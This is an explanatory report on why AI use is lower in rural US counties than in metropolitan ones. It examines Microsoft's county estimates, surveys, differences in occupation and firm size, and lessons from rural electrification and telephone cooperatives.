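# Advanced AI in Dense and Sparse Regions: Who Gets the Benefits, and What Electricity and the Telephone Teach About Remedies

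## What it means for AI to reach some places before others

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and, increasingly, whole pieces of finished work in response to plain requests. Most people use it through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Its use has grown very quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but much more in some places than in others. About a third of working-age people in American metropolitan counties use AI tools, against about a sixth in rural counties, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026). Electric light and the telephone also spread unevenly. Cities had both for decades while many farms had neither, and Congress, federal agencies and farmers built lasting institutions to deal with the problem. Whether any of those institutions would help with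 AI depends a good deal on what sparse places lack.

AI use appears to differ widely between two neighbouring counties in southwest Virginia. Montgomery County, which includes Blacksburg, home of the large public university Virginia Tech, has about 100,000 people, or 256 to the square mile. Floyd County, on a plateau of the Blue Ridge Mountains, covers almost the same area but has about 15,500 people, or 41 to the square mile. More than half of Montgomery's working-age adults use AI, according to Microsoft estimates reported in Cardinal News' *AI use strong in Virginia, with Montgomery County at No. 5 statewide* (2026). Floyd is in a group of counties where between 20% and 30% do, with most of the group nearer 20%.

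A lack of internet infrastructure does not explain the difference. Citizens Telephone Cooperative (2024), which supplies Floyd's telephone and internet service, announced that every home and business in the county could now connect at one gigabit per second. That is a better connection than many city households have.

The Floyd figure is uncertain. Microsoft has few users to observe in a small county, so its researchers supplement the data with a statistical model that draws on neighbouring counties, the local age mix and the type of county (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*). The researchers class Floyd as "metropolitan" because the federal government groups it with Blacksburg. This would tend to raise Floyd's estimate, so the true gap between the two counties may be larger than the published one.

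### Access, adoption, depth of use and benefit

AI can "reach" a place in four senses. *Access* means that people can use it because the line, device and account are available and affordable. *Adoption* means that they do use it. *Depth of use* is how much they use it, how skilfully, and for how valuable a purpose. *Benefit* is what a person or place gains from it, whether income, time, health or something else they value.

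Suppose a two-person plumbing business in Floyd has a fibre line to its office and can use a free chatbot. The owner has access even before she first opens the chatbot. She becomes an adopter when she starts using it every couple of weeks to tidy up an email to a customer. Her use becomes much deeper when she learns to have it draft quotes from her notes, check a job against the building code and chase unpaid invoices, which saves her perhaps five hours a week.

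It is still unclear whether she benefits. Five spare hours are worth money if she can fill them with jobs, but in a county with 41 people per square mile, the next job may be a long drive away or may not exist. She might enjoy the free time instead, a real gain that won't show up in income statistics. Meanwhile, a bigger firm in Blacksburg may be using the same tools to answer every enquiry within minutes, and may start winning her customers. Floyd's plumbing income would then fall despite excellent access and rising adoption.

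People can also benefit from AI without adopting it. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told Axios that AI could help a shrinking pool of rural doctors see more patients (*AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines*, 2026). Those patients would benefit even if they never used a chatbot. Axios adds that the medical advice people get directly from AI is not always good. So places do not always reach the four things in the same order, and a policy aimed at one can fail to bring about the others.

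The two best-known measures of where people use AI illustrate how easily the four run together. Misra and colleagues estimate what they call *AI User Share*, the proportion of a place's working-age population that actively uses AI tools. This is a measure of adoption. It gives the plumber with her fortnightly email the same weight as a Virginia Tech engineer who works with AI all day. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes a different figure, which Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, introduced as the *Anthropic AI Usage Index* (AUI). The formula is a place's share of all Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population:

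AUI = (share of Claude use) ÷ (share of people aged 15 to 64)

An index value of 1 means that a place uses Claude in proportion to its population. Because the researchers count conversations, the index combines how many people use Claude with how much each of them uses it. Ten people who each have one conversation raise it as much as one person who has ten.

Depth of use is hard to rank. Appel and colleagues found that Claude use in countries with low use per head is concentrated in coding, while use in high-use countries is spread more widely across education, science and business. Coding makes up over half of use in India, compared with roughly a third worldwide. Appel and colleagues also found that people in low-use countries more often hand over a complete task, while people in high-use countries more often go back and forth with the model, even after adjusting for the kinds of task.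 Someone who delegates a whole job may get more out of the software than someone who goes back and forth with it, or may just be checking less.

### Why density matters, and why it may matter less here

Any service that runs over a physical network has a large cost that barely depends on how many people use it. A crew that strings a wire or buries a cable down a country road spends about the same whether the road has four houses on it or forty. If a mile of line costs *c*, passes *d* homes, and a fraction *s* of those homes sign up, then the construction cost per customer is

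*c* ÷ (*d* × *s*)

When there are half as many homes per mile of line, each customer's share of the cost doubles. It also doubles when the fraction of homes that sign up is halved, which is why rural network operators care so much about persuading nearly everybody to join.

Floyd's fibre network shows the size of the effect. The Associated Press (2019) reported a plan for about 1,700 miles of cable at a cost of $35 million, or roughly $20,600 a mile. Spinks (2019), writing for the trade association of rural broadband companies, gives the cooperative's density as 18 homes per square mile. Across Floyd's 381 square miles, that comes to about 6,900 homes, or four for each mile of cable, and a construction cost of around $5,100 per home. Citizens expected to break even after about eight years of monthly bills. To cover construction alone in that time, every home in the county would have to pay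 $53 a month, or $106 if only half subscribed. Repairs, staff and interest would be extra.

These are rough sums, but they explain why a company looking for a quick return stays away. A county as thickly settled as Montgomery has about six times as many homes to share the roadside cable. (The saving per home would be less than sixfold, since every house still needs its own connection from the road.)

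AI has high fixed costs too. Companies spend billions of dollars training models and building data centres. But they spread those costs across all their users, and a user in Floyd costs no more to serve than a user in Blacksburg who asks the same question, because nobody has to build anything in Floyd. *Is AI the most rapidly adopted technology ever?* (Thomas, 2026) quotes Sean Seyer, a historian of technology at the University of Kansas, who says AI is "piggybacking" on electrical and broadband networks that already reach nearly everyone. Thomas, who teaches media history at the same university, contrasts this with the telephone in Kansas, where connecting one more farm family could take miles of new line.

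Low population density does not by itself keep AI use low. Stevens County, Minnesota, has fewer than 10,000 people and is even more thinly settled than Floyd, yet Axios (2026) reports that it ranks third in the state for AI use. It has a University of Minnesota campus. The city of Roanoke, not far from Floyd and Montgomery, is far denser than either, but its usage rate of 36.1% is well below Montgomery's. Whatever a university brings with it, including young people, seems to matter more than density.

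Density could still matter indirectly. Someone who trains small firms to use AI, or sets up the software for them, has to drive to each one, so the cost per customer rises with the distance between customers, as it does with cable.

### What AI still needs on the spot

AI depends on several things that have to exist where the user is, though it does not need its own wires. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* treats electricity, an internet connection and basic digital skills as the building blocks. In the United States, electricity is no longer in question, but some people still lack broadband. One in ten Kansas households has none, as does one in three households earning less than $20,000 a year, according to *How AI is fueling digital divide*, a newspaper opinion column (Joslyn, 2026). Devices matter as well. A smartphone is enough to ask a question, but few people would want to prepare a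 year's accounts on one.

The sources seem to disagree about how much skill matters. Appel and colleagues credit AI's rapid spread partly to people being able to use it by typing or speaking, without special training. Joslyn argues that its power grows with the user's money and sophistication, so skilled users pull ahead. Both can be true, because Appel and colleagues are describing how many people adopt AI, while Joslyn is describing how much they can do with it. The plumber could fix her email without a lesson, but she needed some time, and probably a few bad quotes, before she could trust the software with her pricing. Larger firms face a costlier version of the same problem. Appel and colleagues suggest that some will have to modernise their data and reorganise before AI can do complex work for them. Economists call this *complementary investment*, meaning the skills, equipment and reorganisation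 that a technology requires before it pays off.

Finally, people need a reason to use a new technology. A man named Mitchell, who runs a studio in Floyd, told WVTF (2019), a Virginia public radio station, that an early start on the internet had let him build a significant portion of his business online. He and his colleagues have taught people as far away as Denmark and Saudi Arabia. He needed the cable for that, but also a skill to sell and customers who wanted it. Smith concedes that people often lack such a reason to use AI, and he partly blames the industry. He told Axios that companies have to understand people's problems and then make products that are useful and easy.

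### Universal service and the cooperative

*Universal service* is a public commitment that everyone, wherever they live, can get a defined service at an affordable price. Somebody has to decide which service counts (a voice line, a certain internet speed), what "affordable" means, and who makes up the difference when a customer's bill does not cover the cost. One way to make up the difference is *cross-subsidy*, in which a company or a regulator charges some customers more than their service costs so that others can pay less. In the United States, telephone companies pay into a federal Universal Service Fund and pass the charge on to their customers, and the fund pays companies that serve expensive places. Spinks reports that 28% of the money for Floyd's fibre came from one of the fund's programmes, which is consistent with the $10 million in federal funding that the Associated Press mentions.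 Subtracting $10 million lowers the construction cost from about $5,100 a home to about $3,600. The commitment covers access, but it does not require anyone to use the service or ensure that they benefit from it.

A *cooperative* is an enterprise that its users own and govern, usually with one vote each. They elect a board, and any surplus belongs to them. Because it has no outside shareholders waiting for a return, a cooperative can take on projects that take longer to break even. Greg Sapp, who ran Citizens when it started on the fibre, said it could wait eight years to break even because "we don't have stakeholders we have to answer to every quarter". Members may have less control in practice than this structure suggests. Just over 120 came to the 2024 annual meeting, which offered door prizes and a barbecue lunch, while more than 1,800 customers had moved to the company's new television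 service alone. A cooperative also has to pay for the same miles of cable as any other company, which is why Citizens took the federal money.

### From the first networks to 2026

- 1878: the first commercial telephone exchange opens in New Haven, Connecticut.
- 1882: Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station begins supplying electricity in New York.
- 1914: Citizens Telephone Cooperative starts up in Floyd County.
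- 1934: Congress creates the Federal Communications Commission to regulate telephone and radio.
- 1935: President Franklin Roosevelt sets up the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) to lend money for power lines in the countryside.
- 1949: Congress lets the REA lend for rural telephone lines as well.
- 1981: the first mass-market personal computer goes on sale.
- 1996: Congress writes detailed universal service rules into the Telecommunications Act.
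- 2001: just over half of American households have the internet.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2024: Citizens finishes its fibre network in Floyd.
- 2026: Microsoft publishes estimates of AI use for every American county.

### Two expectations

There are good reasons to expect the gap between Floyd and Montgomery to close soon without intervention. Appel and colleagues note that electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it, and that the personal computer took about 20 to reach most American homes. AI has spread faster, reaching in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. In 2025, 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. If AI software runs over existing networks, costs little or nothing to try and answers in plain English, rural places may be only a few years behind, and the sensible policy would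 be to finish the broadband and do nothing more.

Others expect the opposite, that AI will help most in places that already have advantages. People get better at using AI by using it. Places with many skilled workers may get more out of it, pay better as a result, and attract still more skilled workers, some of them from places like Floyd. Appel and colleagues point out that electrification and the internal combustion engine came with a large divergence in living standards between countries, and they suggest that AI's benefits could likewise collect in regions that are already rich. Their claim depends on heavy users gaining more in productivity than light users do, which they had not shown. Smith expects that the gap, left alone, will "exacerbate the opportunity gap" in American life. Smith's company and Anthropic both sell AI, so both have an interest in treating low use as a problem that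 more use would solve.

The two expectations conflict less than they appear to, because one is mostly about adoption and the other mostly about benefit. Floyd could match Montgomery's usage rate by 2030 and still lose plumbing, accounting and legal work to firms in Blacksburg that use the same tools better. Detecting this would take many years of figures on wages, jobs and business income in each place, since counts of users would not show it.

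## How far rural areas trail cities in using AI

The only counts of AI users that cover every American county come from Microsoft, and they measure use rather than benefit. Misra and colleagues at the company's AI for Good Lab estimate that 32.9% of working-age people in metropolitan counties were using AI tools in early 2026, compared with 21.8% in micropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones.

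The US Department of Agriculture grades counties from 1 (most urban) to 9 (most rural), and the researchers count only grades 8 and 9 as rural. In those counties, fewer than 5,000 people live in areas the government classifies as urban. A farmer ten miles outside a town of 6,000 counts as living in a micropolitan county, and Floyd counts as metropolitan.

The gap matters much more to rural people than to the country's world ranking in AI use. The averages imply that micropolitan and rural counties together hold between 10% and 14% of working-age Americans, so their lower adoption leaves the national average, 31.3%, only 1.6 points below the metropolitan figure. Microsoft's announcement attributes the country's rank of 21st partly to uneven adoption at home, but if every county matched the metropolitan average, the national figure would rise only to 32.9%. The United States reached 33.0% in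 the second quarter of 2026 and still ranked 21st, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item on Microsoft's September update.

University towns have the highest rates of AI use. Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) gives 73.2% for Williamsburg, Virginia, home of William and Mary, and 67.2% for Madison County, Idaho, where nearly half the residents are between 18 and 24. Among counties with at least 10,000 working-age residents, the top 15 all have a college or university. Kansas has the same pattern on a smaller scale. Joslyn puts Douglas County, a university county, at 57.2%, and the ten lowest counties, all rural, well below 15%. Ellis County, far out in western Kansas but with its own university, is at 31.4%, almost exactly the national average.

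Big cities differ from each other nearly as much as cities differ from the countryside. Among the 35 largest metropolitan areas, Axios reports that the share of people using AI ranges from just over 25% in Pittsburgh to almost 40% in Washington, D.C. Pittsburgh's rate is closer to the micropolitan average than to Washington's. The urban-rural gap also appears within states. In Minnesota, according to Axios, 28.4% of working-age people in metropolitan counties use AI, compared with 13.1% in rural ones. Both rates are below the national rates for such counties.

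The spring figures still appear to be the latest for counties. Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, told Route Fifty that he planned to repeat the study after three months, partly to see how much use falls in college towns when students go home.

### How Microsoft gets from a laptop to a county

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AI User Share to compare countries. Comparing counties is harder because many have very small populations.

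The data are telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker, mostly from desktop and laptop computers. The researchers count only "stable" users, those with at least 90 minutes of use in a month, which removes bots and devices that appear only briefly. They then calculate the share of those users who opened ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot or another major AI service.

They place each computer in a county by its IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection. This method is imprecise near county lines and presumably counts people where they connect rather than where they live. Someone who lives in Floyd County but uses AI only at work in Blacksburg would add to Montgomery County's total. Counties that many residents leave for work would therefore appear to use AI a little less than they do.

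The next difficulty is noise. Harding County, New Mexico, has 635 people. If 100 of them were stable users and the true rate of AI use was 16%, chance alone would typically throw the observed rate off by nearly four points in either direction. With 10,000 users, the typical error would be under half a point. So the researchers fit a statistical model that leans on a county's own data where there is plenty and on other information where there isn't. In words, the model is

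log-odds of AI use = national baseline + age mix and county type + state effect + neighbour effect + noise

The odds are the chance that a person uses AI divided by the chance that they don't. Working with the logarithm of the odds keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. If the fitted effect of being rural halved the odds, a county where 33% of people would otherwise use AI would have an estimated rate of about 20%, and one that would otherwise be at 10% would be at about 5%.

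The neighbour effect rests on the assumption that adjoining counties, including those that touch only at a corner, tend to be alike. The state effect captures whatever a state's counties have in common, such as policy or the local economy. A precision term that grows with the number of users determines how much weight the county's own data gets relative to this other information. New York County's estimate therefore comes largely from its own data, while Harding's comes almost entirely from its neighbours, its age mix and its type.

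The researchers judged the results for 268 of the 3,143 counties unreliable, for instance because a county had far more computers than its population could explain. They replaced those figures with simpler estimates based on each county's age mix and state.

The numbers so far cover only people who regularly use a Microsoft-linked computer. To estimate AI use in the whole population, the researchers adjust for how many residents have a desktop or laptop, how many have smartphones relative to computers, and how many have broadband. In a simplified example, 30% of computer users in each of two counties use AI, but 90% of residents in the first county have a computer and a connection, compared with 70% in the second. Adjusting for access gives 27% and 21%, so the second county gets a lower figure even though its connected residents use AI at the same rate. This adjustment is right for counting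 users in the whole population, but it means that some of the 16.7-point gap comes from data on computers and broadband rather than from observed AI use. Misra and colleagues do not publish the gap before and after this step, so the size of that part is unknown.

Finally, they multiply every county's figure by the same factor so that the national average matches Microsoft's separate national estimate. They then average the counties into groups, weighting each county by its working-age population.

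This last step probably accounts for small discrepancies in the press. Lichtenberg (2026), in *America's new AI map shows something surprising*, gives Williamsburg as 73.7%, where Route Fifty has 73.2%, Harrisonburg, Virginia, as 67.9% against 67.5%, and Maryland as 36.5% against 36.3%. In relative terms, each later figure is about 0.6% lower than his. The researchers seem to have cut the national total slightly between an early version and the final one, which would have lowered every county's figure by the same factor. The size of the gap in percentage points therefore depends on which national total they choose, but the two-to-one ratio does not.

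### What the model's own checks can show

To test the model, Misra and colleagues removed one state at a time, refitted the model on the others, and predicted the missing state's counties from age mix and county type alone. They compared these predictions with the estimates they get when the state is included. Across 1,602 counties, the average error was 2.0 percentage points and the correlation was 0.88, which means the predictions capture about 77% of the variation between counties.

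Both sets of figures in this comparison come from the same model. The comparison is less circular in large counties, where the full estimate stays close to what the researchers observed, and the result does show that age mix and county type predict recorded AI use well in states left out of the fitting. But the researchers adjusted both sets of figures for devices and broadband in the same way before comparing them, which pushes the two towards agreement.

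A bigger limitation is that the test covered only the 1,602 counties with more than 10,000 stable users. The other 1,541, about half of all counties, must include nearly every rural county, because few places with so little urban population could have that many regular Microsoft users. The 2.0-point error is therefore a fair guide to accuracy in a suburb of Dallas but not in Harding County.

The second check tested the neighbour effect. In each of the five most populous states, the researchers held out blocks of adjoining counties, about a fifth of the total, and predicted their values with and without information on location. Using location reduced the error by 10% to 18% in California, Florida and Pennsylvania, but in Texas and New York it made no difference or slightly increased the error. Borrowing data from neighbouring counties seems to help modestly, and nobody knows how well it works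 among the emptiest counties of the Plains, whose neighbours also have little data.

### Whether the method creates the gap

The model uses county type as an input, but it estimates the size of the rural effect from usage records rather than assuming it. If computer users in rural counties had opened ChatGPT as often as those in Chicago, the estimated effect would have been close to zero, so the reported gap must reflect some real difference in behaviour.

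The method does make small rural counties look more alike than they are. If a county has little data, the model moves its estimate towards what is typical for a rural place with its age mix and neighbours. The average for all rural counties can still be about right, because the errors in individual counties may cancel out, but a single county's figure and its place in a ranking are much less reliable. This makes it harder to find the counties that could show others how to catch up. If a librarian in a Nebraska county had got half the town using AI, for example, the model would tend to pull that county's estimate back towards the rural norm.

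Some press coverage reports that the gap remains after adjusting for age, income and other demographic differences. This comes from Lichtenberg's interview with Lavista Ferres, who said that "even controlling for all those factors, you still have a big gap" but gave no number. The technical report by Misra and colleagues doesn't give one either. Its only regression that adjusts for income tests whether counties with more professional or manufacturing jobs have higher AI use, holding county type, age and income constant. The report does not show how much lower use is in a rural county than in a metropolitan one with the same age mix and income.

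Lavista Ferres may well be right, but confirming it with a regression on Microsoft's county estimates would again be circular, because for small counties the estimates already contain the effect of county type. A sound test would have to use only counties with plenty of data, and hardly any of those are rural. Even then, the result would not show why rural use is lower. Lavista Ferres himself told Route Fifty that "we are only seeing correlation".

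Microsoft's figures are also weak on phone use, because the researchers see mostly computers and infer phone use from how many people own phones. A mechanic who has no computer but asks ChatGPT about engine faults on his phone all day is counted only through an assumption about what phone owners do. If people like him are common in rural areas and use AI heavily, the gap is smaller than the figures indicate, but it could be larger if most people without a computer have no interest in AI.

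Misra and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft's users may differ from everyone else and that no independent county data exist to check the estimates against. Their employer sells AI, and its president has publicly championed closing the rural gap. These interests are a reason to want outside evidence, though it is hard to see how they would have biased the comparison between counties.

### What surveys add

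Surveys ask people directly, so they count AI use on phones and do not depend on any company's software, and they find far more AI users than Microsoft does. In February 2026, about half of American adults told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots (*About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University poll, found in May that 65% had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that in a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 57% of adults lived in a household where someone had used AI in the previous two months.

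Differences in the questions don't explain why Pew's and Elon's figures are higher than Microsoft's 31.3%. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines a user as someone who used a generative AI product during the reported period, which is no stricter than using one in the past week. Pew's and Elon's figures also include people over 65, who use AI least, while Microsoft's leaves them out. Either many people overstate their AI use to pollsters or Microsoft's records miss many users.

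If it is the second, the size of the rural gap depends on where the missing users live. The table shows two possibilities, both taking Pew's figure of 50% as the true national rate. In one, Microsoft misses the same share of users everywhere. In the other, the users it misses make up the same share of the population everywhere.

| Assumption | Metropolitan | Rural | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's published estimates | 32.9% | 16.2% | 2.0 |
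| 50% nationally, missing users in proportion to recorded ones | 52.6% | 25.9% | 2.0 |
| 50% nationally, missing users spread evenly | 51.6% | 34.9% | 1.5 |

The proportional version cannot be right everywhere, because multiplying every county's rate by about 1.6 would put AI use in Williamsburg at 117% of working-age people. Places with high recorded use must have proportionally fewer missing users, since fewer of their people remain uncounted. If the surveys are correct, this favours an estimate nearer to the last row.

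A rough test using the surveys supports the claim that age and income do not account for the gap. In the Census survey, reported AI use rose from 40.2% in households earning under $25,000 to 76.7% in those earning $150,000 or more. Even if every rural household were in the bottom group and every metropolitan household in the top one, income would produce a ratio of 1.9, slightly less than Microsoft's two-to-one ratio. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) gives daily use as 31% among people aged 18 to 29, 34% among those aged 30 to 49, and 19% among those aged 50 to 64. If every rural worker were over 50 and every city worker were in their thirties or forties, age would produce a ratio of 1.8.

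Real places differ far less than that, so age and income together should fall well short of explaining a twofold gap. This supports Lavista Ferres, unless Microsoft's method has exaggerated the gap. The kinds of work people do could account for much of the rest of the difference.

Misra and colleagues find that counties with the largest shares of 18-to-24-year-olds have more than three times the AI use of counties with the smallest shares. But age alone can't explain the difference, because Pew finds that people in their twenties are no more likely than people in their thirties and forties to use a chatbot every day. Being a student may matter more, since AI does coursework well. Students also write their essays on laptops, where Microsoft's records are best, so those records may overstate how far college towns are ahead of towns where fewer people work on laptops.

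Appel and colleagues found that Washington, D.C., Utah, California, New York and Virginia led in Claude use per working-age person. D.C., Utah and Virginia also rank high on Microsoft's measure, AI User Share, even though the two companies have different customers. But Lichtenberg reports that Microsoft has Texas ahead of California, and New York only 14th. The spread is also much wider for Claude. D.C.'s Claude use is 3.82 times what its population would predict, while its AI User Share of about 40% is only 1.3 times the national average. Part of the difference comes from who chooses Claude, but Anthropic also counts conversations while Microsoft counts people, so a city with many heavy users would stand out much more in Anthropic's data. If the same holds between cities and rural areas, the gap in how heavily people use AI is larger than the gap in how many use it. State figures can't show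 whether it does, because every state has both cities and rural areas.

Opinion surveys show an urban-rural gap in the same direction as the usage data. According to Axios, more than half of urban respondents think AI is likely to act in the public interest, compared with fewer than 40% of rural respondents. This measures trust rather than use, and people sometimes use things they distrust.

All of this evidence is consistent with lower use in the countryside, and nearly all of it with especially high use around universities. The size of the gap is less certain. If Microsoft's figures are right, a working-age person in a rural county is about half as likely to use AI as one in a metropolitan county. If the surveys are right about the national total and the users missing from Microsoft's figures are spread evenly, the figure is about two-thirds, and it could be higher if phone-only users are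 concentrated in rural areas. A large national poll could narrow this down. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults. Based on the population shares above, about 500 to 700 of them would live outside metropolitan counties. The margin of error for that group would be about four percentage points, easily small enough to distinguish a half from two-thirds for micropolitan and rural counties combined, but the sample would be too small to say much about rural counties alone.

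## Why people and firms in sparse areas use AI less

Differences in jobs probably explain more of the gap in AI use between rural areas and cities than any other single cause. Rural areas have fewer lawyers and programmers, who spend most of the day reading and producing text or code, which chatbots handle well. A roofer may spend an hour on invoices and the rest of the day roofing. Nobody has directly measured how much of the gap these differences explain, though, and they overlap with several other possible causes.

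### The work people do

Misra and colleagues find that, after adjusting for county type, age and income, AI use is higher in counties with more jobs in professional and technical services, information, finance and health care. It is lower in counties with more jobs in farming, construction, mining and manufacturing.

These are correlations, and the researchers warn that they do not show why adoption differs. The regressions leave out education, so some of the apparent effect of having many engineering firms may come from having many graduates. They are also weak evidence about the emptiest counties. Microsoft's estimates for those counties are based largely on age and county type, and the regressions hold both constant, which leaves little variation for industry to explain. The pattern therefore comes mainly from populous counties.

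The January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that the share of a state's workers in computer and mathematical occupations accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation between states in Claude use per working-age person. Income was a less clear predictor.

The researchers give the slope as 0.36% more use for each 1% increase in the share of tech workers, which is hard to believe if taken literally. The September 2025 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that the lowest state in the top quarter used Claude 2.3 times as much per head as the highest state in the bottom quarter. At that slope, tech workers alone would explain the gap only if the first state had about ten times the second's share of them. The researchers probably mean that each extra percentage point of tech workers goes with a score 0.36 higher on the usage index. A state with 6% of its workforce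 in tech jobs would then score about 1.4 higher than a state with 2%.

The researchers also compared each state's full mix of occupations with the mix of work that people bring to Claude, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistic that is zero when two mixes are identical and grows as they differ. States whose jobs more closely resemble the work people bring to Claude use it more. Use tends to be higher in states with many designers and writers, and lower in states with many drivers and warehouse workers.

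Occupations may not predict the use of other AI tools so well. About a third of Claude conversations involve computing tasks, so a count of programmers is bound to track Claude closely. But the state data do suggest that jobs matter more than density. The bottom quarter in 2025 included Wyoming and North Dakota, but also South Carolina and Alabama, which are much more thickly settled. Utah, which has fewer people per square mile than either of those two, was near the top. (Most people in Utah live in or near Salt Lake City, so the state is less rural than its density suggests.)

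Data on individuals show the same pattern. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that 51.8% of Korean workers use generative AI for their jobs. Use is concentrated among professional, managerial and office workers, and is much lower among sales, service and manual workers. It also rises with a job's *exposure*, the share of its tasks that AI could do or help with.

### Two invented counties

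An example with made-up numbers shows how large a gap the mix of industries can create by itself. City County and Farm County differ only in their mix of industries, and workers in the same industry are equally likely to use AI in both.

| Industry | Workers who use AI (both counties) | Share of City County's workers | Share of Farm County's workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, finance, information | 60% | 30% | 10% |
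| Health care and education | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Shops and factories | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Farming, construction, transport, restaurants | 10% | 20% | 40% |

A county's overall rate is the sum, across industries, of the share of workers in each industry multiplied by the share of them who use AI:

City County: (0.30 × 60) + (0.25 × 40) + (0.25 × 20) + (0.20 × 10) = 35%

Farm County: (0.10 × 60) + (0.20 × 40) + (0.30 × 20) + (0.40 × 10) = 24%

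The 11-point gap in AI use between sparse and dense areas comes entirely from differences in the mix of occupations. An accountant in a farm county is just as likely to use AI as one in a city, but accountants make up a smaller share of workers in farm counties.

Suppose that a tenth of the workers in every Farm County industry have no usable internet connection and so cannot use AI. The county's rate falls from 24% to 21.6%, and the gap grows to 13.4 points. A subsidy that connected all of these workers would raise the rate by at most 2.4 points. The other 11 points of the gap would remain because the county has more jobs like roofing and fewer like accounting, and neither faster broadband nor cheaper accounts would change that.

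Farm County's rate is about two-thirds of City County's, whereas Microsoft estimates that rural use is half the metropolitan rate. For the gap to be that large, the counties' industries would have to differ more than they do in this example, or adoption within each industry would have to differ too. Adoption within industries may well differ, since an accountant in a city firm may have specialist clients and colleagues who swap tips. National averages for an industry would not show that difference.

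Density may also have shaped the mix of industries. A patent lawyer needs more clients than Farm County can supply, so she sets up in the city. If density does have this effect, low density reduces AI use by limiting which employers can survive in a place.

### Small firms

The best evidence on firms comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that about 18% of firms had done so in the winter of 2025 to 2026. Those firms employed 32% of workers at the businesses the survey covers, because larger firms are more likely to use AI. A county where most people work for small firms will therefore have a smaller share of its workers at employers that use AI.

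Firm size matters less than these two averages suggest, because it makes little difference among small firms. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 and found AI use rates of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249, and 27.9% for those with 50 to 99. The rate was between 21% and 24% in every size class below 50 employees. Firms with one to four employees, at 23.3%, had a slightly higher rate than firms with five to nine.

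If 20 of every 100 workers in a county moved from firms with at least 250 employees to firms with fewer than 50, the share of workers whose employer uses AI would fall by less than four points. That is a real disadvantage, but far too small to halve a rate of around a third.

Industry makes a bigger difference than firm size. In the spring of 2026, the AI use rate was 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance, but around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, Minneapolis Fed, 2026) puts agriculture, transport, construction, and hotels and restaurants all below 10%. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* also finds that AI use differs less by firm size than by industry.

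Sparse areas tend to have smaller firms and fewer firms in the industries that use AI most, and these two disadvantages can compound. AI use reaches 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and few sparse counties have a large bank's head office.

AI use also began rising later among small firms. The U.S. Census Bureau found that it grew between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. By the autumn, use among firms with one to four workers had risen from under 20% to 23.3%, but the largest firms had gained more percentage points.

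The national figure reached 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a tabulation of Census data by the consultant Kent Applied. The Census Bureau then reworded the question to ask about "Super Intelligence", the term an executive order had told federal agencies to use for AI. The next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new wording does not seem to have changed the total much.

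Other measures of business use are far higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. That figure comes from payment records, and the firms in those records may be more eager to adopt new software than a typical rural firm. Workers also use AI when their employers do not report it. The San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in late 2025 about 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work. A survey of firms could therefore miss an office manager in a small town who uses a free chatbot to write letters.

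The Census survey has no rural breakdown. According to Bonney and colleagues, the Bureau publishes results for the nation, states, industries, size classes and the 25 largest metropolitan areas. Subtracting those metropolitan areas from the national total would still leave smaller cities such as Boise and Toledo mixed in with rural areas. The survey also excludes farms, the most distinctively rural businesses. Only about 10% of the firms that the Bureau contacted for its special AI questions replied.

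State figures are the nearest substitute, and they show a small gap. Garcia Luna averaged the rates for Minnesota, Montana, North Dakota and South Dakota and got about 18%, when the national rate was around 20%. Minnesota was at 20%, which implies an average of about 17% for the other three, all among the most thinly settled states in the country. The rate in the countryside could be lower, since some of those firms are in Billings, Fargo and Sioux Falls. Still, the gap between sparse states and the rest of the country appears much smaller than twofold. If Microsoft's twofold gap is right, much of it must come from differences within states, or from people's use of AI outside the functions that firms report.

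### Age, education and a contrary result from Italy

Counties with more young adults use AI more, and many rural counties lose young adults who leave for college and then take jobs in cities. This reduces the number of AI users even if the people who stay are no warier of AI than people elsewhere, but age differences alone cannot account for a twofold gap in use.

Education also affects AI use. In Korea, workers with a four-year degree use generative AI at significantly higher rates than those who stopped at high school. Graduates also hold most of the office jobs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from schooling and how much from the jobs it leads to.

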